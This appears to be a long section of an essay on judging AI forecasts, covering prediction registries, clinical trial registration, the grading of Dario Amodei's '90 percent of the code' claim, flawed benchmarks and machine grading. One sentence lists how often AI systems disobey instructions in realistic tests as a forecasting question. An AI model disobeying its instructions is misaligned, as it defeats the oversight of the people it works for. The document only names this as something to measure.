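Suppose two forecasters both give AI an 80% chance of surpassing people at nearly everything by 2040. If that happens, one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 95%, so their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 4% and 76%. Now suppose both predict next year's benchmarks perfectly, and the results lead them to raise the 80% to 95%. Their overall probabilities become about 5% and 90%. Both are more worried, but the benchmark results don't show whether 5% or 95% was the better figure, which is nearly their whole disagreement. It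 is therefore unsurprising that the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

Habits of judgement may carry over from one subject to another more easily than knowledge does. A forecaster who is badly overconfident about nanotechnology and mathematics contests could well be overconfident about catastrophe too, and this is the most defensible part of Garfinkel's case. Correcting for overconfidence would lower a forecast of 99%, but whether the right answer is 70% or 7% still depends on the arguments.

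Forecasts about the economy are somewhat closer to what people can already test. But accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores didn't carry over even to forecasts of AI companies' revenue in the same year. The participants in AI Digest's survey badly underestimated that revenue, as did Cotra and Wildeford. Growth of 30% a year across the whole economy is much further removed from benchmarks, because it would require AI to speed up construction, transport, medicine and many other kinds of work. Slow progress in some of these could hold back the rest, however well the models score.

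Better evidence would come from forecasts about the disputed steps. For catastrophe, those include how often AI systems disobey instructions in realistic tests, whether developers notice before release, and whether they then delay the product. For the economy, they include how much output rises at firms that adopt AI and which tasks still need people. A forecaster who did well on such questions would deserve more trust on the larger ones, particularly if she had said beforehand, as Christiano did, how much each answer should change her view.

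## What registries and record-keeping can correct

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their olympiad wager easily because Christiano had published both their probabilities more than three years before the result. Most claims about AI come from interviews, essays and social media posts, where nobody fixes the wording or says what would count as a miss. People who enter a forecast in a registry have to do both before the outcome is known.

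### The parts of a registry

A complete registry would have eight parts, each of which prevents a different error.

| Part | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Time stamp | Claiming after an event to have predicted it |
| Wording that nobody can alter | Softening or sharpening a forecast once the outcome is known |
| Resolution criteria | Deciding afterwards what the claim meant |
| Stated probability | Treating a guess and a near-certainty alike |
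| Promise of completeness | Showing the hits and leaving out the misses |
| Independent grader | Excusing one's own near misses |
| Log of revisions | Passing off a late forecast as an early one |
| Comparison forecast from the same day | Giving credit for something everyone expected |

The first two parts are easy to provide, since a dated post that other people have copied supplies both. A forecaster can also keep a claim secret and still prove its date. She publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and releases the text later so that anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the words haven't changed. But neither part would have stopped the stock-tip swindler, whose letters all had postmarks. Someone could use the same trick with hashes by publishing fifty and later releasing only the three predictions that came true.

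To prevent that, the forecaster has to promise a complete record, ideally with numbered entries and a scope stated in advance. If she promises to log every dated claim about AI that she makes in public, and her admirers quote entries 7, 19 and 42 out of 50, readers know there are 47 others to look up. If she makes a forecast on a podcast and doesn't log it, they can also see that she broke her promise.

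A log of revisions matters because forecasting gets easier as the date approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in January, 50% in June and 95% on the day before it happens. Her Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.0025. A reader who sees only the last forecast will think the forecaster saw the event coming, though in January she thought it unlikely.

With a comparison forecast on record, a grader doesn't have to guess how likely a prediction was to come true by chance. For example, the Manifold question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* covered the same software test as AI Digest's survey. At one point traders gave a 59% chance that the best score by the end of 2025 would be between 75% and 85%, and a 31% chance that it would be between 85% and 90%. The best score was 80.9%. A forecaster who had given the correct range a 90%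 chance on the same day would have rated it only about 1.5 times as likely as the traders did, so she would deserve little credit for foresight. The survey's median forecast was 88%, which fell in the range that traders thought about half as likely.

### Where people keep their forecasts

The best-known services each have some of these parts. Metaculus publishes questions with fixed criteria, and users give probabilities they can update until a question closes. Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002, publishes long-range predictions with the predictor's reasons, and a challenger can turn one into a bet whose winnings go to charity. Fatebook lets people log their own predictions with probabilities, reminds them when a prediction falls due and shows them how well calibrated they are.

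| | Who words the claim | Who resolves it | Which of a person's forecasts it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Question writers and moderators | The site's staff | Answers from one account to the site's questions |
| Long Bets | The predictor or the two bettors | The Long Now Foundation | The few claims the person chose to publish there |
| Fatebook | The user | The user | Whatever the user remembers to log |
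| Public wager | The two bettors | The bettors or an agreed judge | One disagreement |

No prediction registry captures everything a person predicts. Fatebook could come closest, because adding an entry takes only seconds, but entries are private unless the user shares them, and nobody checks whether the user logged their embarrassing predictions. Metaculus keeps a fuller public record of each account, but an AI commentator who answers forty of its questions may make her boldest claims elsewhere.

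Long Bets is useful for predictions that could otherwise be reinterpreted later. Its first bet, from 2002, is between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil, who predicted that one would. To pass the test, a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation, and the two men agreed on detailed rules for the interviews and judges. Kurzweil can't defend this prediction by saying that he meant decades, because he agreed to a date and a procedure, and Kapor would dispute any loose reading.

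Wagers also put predictions on record, but they reveal only roughly what each side believes. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet in which Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) that a crash would happen by the end of 2026. The break-even probability is 5/(5 + 25), or 16.7%. If both want to make money, Remmelt must think a crash is more likely than that and Marcus must think it is less likely, but a reader can't tell from the bet whether Remmelt's estimate is 20% or 90%.

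Their definition of a crash is precise but extreme. At least two of three things must happen: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, so its revenue would have to fall by more than 90% to meet the first condition in 2026. Share prices could halve without Remmelt winning. The bet will have a clear winner, but a loss for Remmelt would not prove that people who warned of an AI bubble were mistaken.

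### What happened when medical trials had to register

Medicine provides some evidence that results differ when people have to declare their claims in advance. A 1997 American law led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers now state before a trial ends which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

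Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

A heart trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Researchers who haven't committed to a main outcome in advance can look at the results and present the most favourable measure as the main one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome, while all 25 later ones did. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have presented those results as the main ones, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56%) could have been reported as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on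 their main outcome. That is very close to the rate among the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, and they can't establish it from their data. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. They find some alternatives unlikely. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments weren't generally tested against stronger comparators. Drug companies contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute was more closely involved in running the later trials.

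The main outcomes also changed. In the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier ones had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with 4 of the later ones. Such measures may be easier to change than death rates. However, among trials whose main outcome was an event such as death, heart attack, stroke or a blood clot, the success rate still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. This rough sorting suggests that the change in outcomes doesn't explain the fall in the success rate.

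Success rates are also low among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 mega-trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, and that their results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. If the heart trials grew over time, some decline in their success rate would be expected without a registry, though 8% is low even for very large trials.

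The comparison between clinical trials and forecasting is closest for essays and scenarios. An author who makes thirty claims about AI is like a researcher with thirty measurements, because admirers can decide afterwards that the claim that came true was the point of the essay. Authors could prevent this by marking their central claims when they publish, but few have a strong incentive to. Many leading medical journals gave researchers an incentive when they began refusing trials they hadn't registered in advance, while journalists interview forecasters whether or not they have registered their predictions.

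### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much-disputed prediction about AI and coding. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "we are not far from the world" where AI is writing 90% of the code, and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

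This statement has a number and a date, which is more than most predictions have. But it leaves open whose code he meant, which code counts and how sure he was. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests he was drawing on Anthropic's experience, but "the code" sounds like code in general.

The early verdicts were harsh. In September 2025, The Information ran a column saying that the prediction had not come true. Its reporters asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. Taylor graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a relevant measure. Taylor may be right about what matters, but it is hard to see what "90 percent of the code" could refer to other than lines.

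A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the prediction more carefully, taking it to be about Anthropic alone. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within the company and, when asked about all of Anthropic's code, had answered "on many teams". Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared code. Counting every useful script, including those that people run once and discard, would bring the share closer to 90%. The post concludes that the prediction was probably false, and criticizes Amodei more for not admitting this than for getting it wrong.

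It calls its narrow reading charitable. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei* doubted that, expecting AI to write the largest share of code at companies that produce routine code with minor variations. But Anthropic has unusual reasons to use its own product, so the narrow reading may still help Amodei.

Verdicts on Amodei's prediction became more favorable in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his prediction had come true "at least at some places", but called it a very weak criterion.

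The technology blog Daring Fireball saved Amodei's 90% prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Instead, its *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be generating 90% of the lines of code written on March 13, 2026, six months after Amodei's deadline. The post also points out that AI was producing programs nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much code as before and AI writes ten times as much, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%, even though it hasn't replaced any human work.

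Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders include scripts and experimental code when they say 90% or more. It calls the lower figure conservative because it can't attribute every line and some of the remainder was produced automatically rather than by people.

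| Code counted | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | End of 2024 | Over 30% |
| Code reaching production, all companies (Claude's estimate) | September 2025 | 20–25% |
| Code merged at Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic's code (Cherny's statement) | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" |
| Code merged at Anthropic (Anthropic's count) | May 2026 | Over 80% |

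The first row comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which used a program trained to distinguish functions written by people from those written by AI. The row looks odd beside another of Anthropic's figures, which puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025. The two counts probably measure different things, since an AI company is unlikely to have been ten times slower than other American programmers to use AI. Anthropic's early figure probably left out much of the code that engineers copied from a chat window. Without a fixed way of counting, a share of 90% can describe very different amounts of automation.

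Amodei was wrong by a wide margin if he meant code everywhere. If he meant merged code at Anthropic, he was right about the direction but probably missed the deadline. He comes close to being right on time only if we count throwaway scripts at Anthropic.

### An entry that two strangers would resolve alike

In March 2025, Amodei could have registered the narrow version of his claim like this:

1. Claim: AI models will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase in September 2025.
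2. What counts: lines that someone adds or changes, including suggestions a programmer accepts. If a person rewrites an AI's line before merging it, the line counts as the person's. Copied libraries, data files and code that ordinary software generates automatically don't count for either side, and neither do scripts that nobody merges.
3. Evidence: a count from Anthropic's records that an outside auditor, named now, confirms by the end of 2025. A figure of 89.9% is a miss.
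4. If no count appears: the claim resolves as false.
5. Probability: a number from Amodei.

The fourth rule is strict because Anthropic holds the records. If missing evidence voided the question, the company could avoid a recorded miss by keeping the count private. On the fifth rule, Redwood Research guesses that "three to six months" implied about a 65% chance by the end of six months, but only Amodei could have said what probability he meant.

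Testing a prediction's wording on awkward cases before anyone knows the result would show whether it works. Suppose AI drafts 100 lines of code and a programmer rewrites 15 of them before merging. Two strangers reading the registry entry should both credit 85 lines to AI and 15 to the programmer. If they disagree, the author can still fix the wording without favoring either side.

The claim about twelve months needs a separate entry, with its own probability and a threshold for "essentially all". Amodei said "may", which fits a belief of 10% as well as one of 60%, so no outcome could prove him wrong. A claim about all software would need different evidence, perhaps a random sample of projects and a detection program chosen in advance. Public projects are the easiest to sample, but they leave out most of the code that companies keep private.

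A registry can record a prediction perfectly even when the prediction is about the wrong quantity. Redwood Research guesses that AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood would prefer predictions about which tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up engineers, which would be more informative about AI progress but considerably harder to resolve.

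Taylor lists a larger claim that is still unresolved, Anthropic's expectation that AI systems will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Supporters and critics of the company could agree now, before either side knows the results, on which tests would settle it.

### Which questions people answer

Nobody has to register a forecast, so a registry attracts people who expect to do well and leaves out offhand remarks that may have influenced far more readers. Forecasters can also choose easy questions or use several accounts. Someone with eight accounts can give every possible set of answers to three yes-or-no questions, so one account will get all three right. Requiring real names would prevent the use of multiple accounts, but it would put off people whose employers might dislike their forecasts.

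Prizes can also distort forecasts, because the best way to win may be to gamble. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance that each one was correct. He took account of how many competitors had made similar predictions. Even a complete and accurate record of that contest wouldn't show what the winner believed.

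The available questions are also a skewed sample of what matters. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count, by topic, of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting systems. Over half were about security and defence, nearly all of them from one database of armed conflicts, and 4% were about science and technology. Of the 914 questions that came from Polymarket, 468 were about sport and 15 about science and technology.

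Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* makes a similar complaint about prediction markets, which favour questions with quick, clear answers, such as who will win a football match. After the United States seized Venezuela's president, people might have wanted to know whether this would weaken international law, or whether an attempt at nation-building would work. Such questions take years to resolve, depend on other events or have no obvious test. In AI, the same pressure favours asking about next year's benchmark scores over asking whether companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time.

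More precise criteria can also make a result less fair. The same post describes bettors who understood events correctly but lost on technicalities. A grader could reduce this unfairness by recording the official result and noting when most readers would have understood the question differently. The note shouldn't change the score, because that would restart the arguments the criteria were meant to prevent.

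### Yardsticks that disappear

AI Digest voided the persuasion question in its survey because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025. The median participant had given a 40% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion would rise.

Voiding a question can change how a forecasting record looks. The median forecasts averaged 0.26 on the other three questions about OpenAI's ratings. If the organisers had ruled that the fourth rating didn't rise because its category no longer existed, that forecast would have scored 0.16 and brought the average down to 0.23. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised the rating, the average would have been 0.28. Registries should therefore keep displaying void questions, so that readers can see how much depended on them.

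Published results can also be revised. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best score on OSWorld, the test of computer use, and later raised it to 72.6%. The survey's median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. A log of revisions should include the grader's corrections to results as well as the forecaster's changes to predictions.

SWE-bench Verified had a more serious fault. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that wrote correct code for every problem but failed those tests would score about 84%. The survey's participants had forecast 88%, and the faulty tests may explain part of their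 miss.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up, so nobody knows what a sound version of the test would have shown. Question writers can't foresee such discoveries, but they can name a substitute test in advance and save a copy of the original. They can also say whether a discredited result still counts. It probably should count in a record of past forecasts, because participants predicted the published score, but it should carry a warning that it is weaker evidence about AI than they thought.

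### Grading by machine

Language models could make it practical to collect predictions that nobody registered. A program could search a commentator's posts, extract each claim, propose criteria for judging it and look up the result. The reader who proposed such a program for Taylor's list thought it could start with posts that predict benchmark numbers and check them against a database. Such a program would work better than Spicer's trial with o3-mini, which could not look anything up. It would still miss deleted posts and private remarks.

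When most predictions fail, even a small rate of grading errors can greatly inflate the hit rate. Suppose a program grades 1,000 bold predictions, of which 50 came true, and makes a mistake 5% of the time in each direction. It will correctly mark about 47 of the successes, but it will also mark about 47 of the 950 failures as successes. Half of the reported hits will be false, and the reported hit rate will be 9.5% instead of 5%. With an error rate of 1%, about one reported hit in six is still false. Having a person check every reported hit and a sample of the misses would remove most of this error with modest effort.

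Graders could also use a language model to estimate how likely an old prediction looked at the time. In principle, a model trained only on text from before 2021 could supply this missing estimate without hindsight. Paleka and colleagues study the related practice of testing AI forecasters on past questions, and show several ways that later knowledge can leak into the tests.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" couldn't have been certain until 2036, so a forecaster who knows that the question has resolved can work out that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way without any forecasting. Test designers can prevent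 this by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

Questions that people write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset of such questions included whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in the dataset were similarly over-specific, although they call this estimate subjective. Simple programs could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting patterns in the wording.

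Search engines can also leak later information into results restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but their ranking reflected later knowledge of what would matter. Some pages also had false dates. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee didn't announce until October of that year.

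The stated end date of a model's knowledge is not fully reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of the meeting. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models only on events at least a few months after the stated date, or only on events after the model's release.

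A model with even a little knowledge of later events will tend to overestimate how easy old successes were to predict, much as Fischhoff's students did. Forecasts made before the event avoid this problem. A registry could collect probabilities from several models on the day someone enters a new forecast and store them unaltered beside it for future graders to compare.
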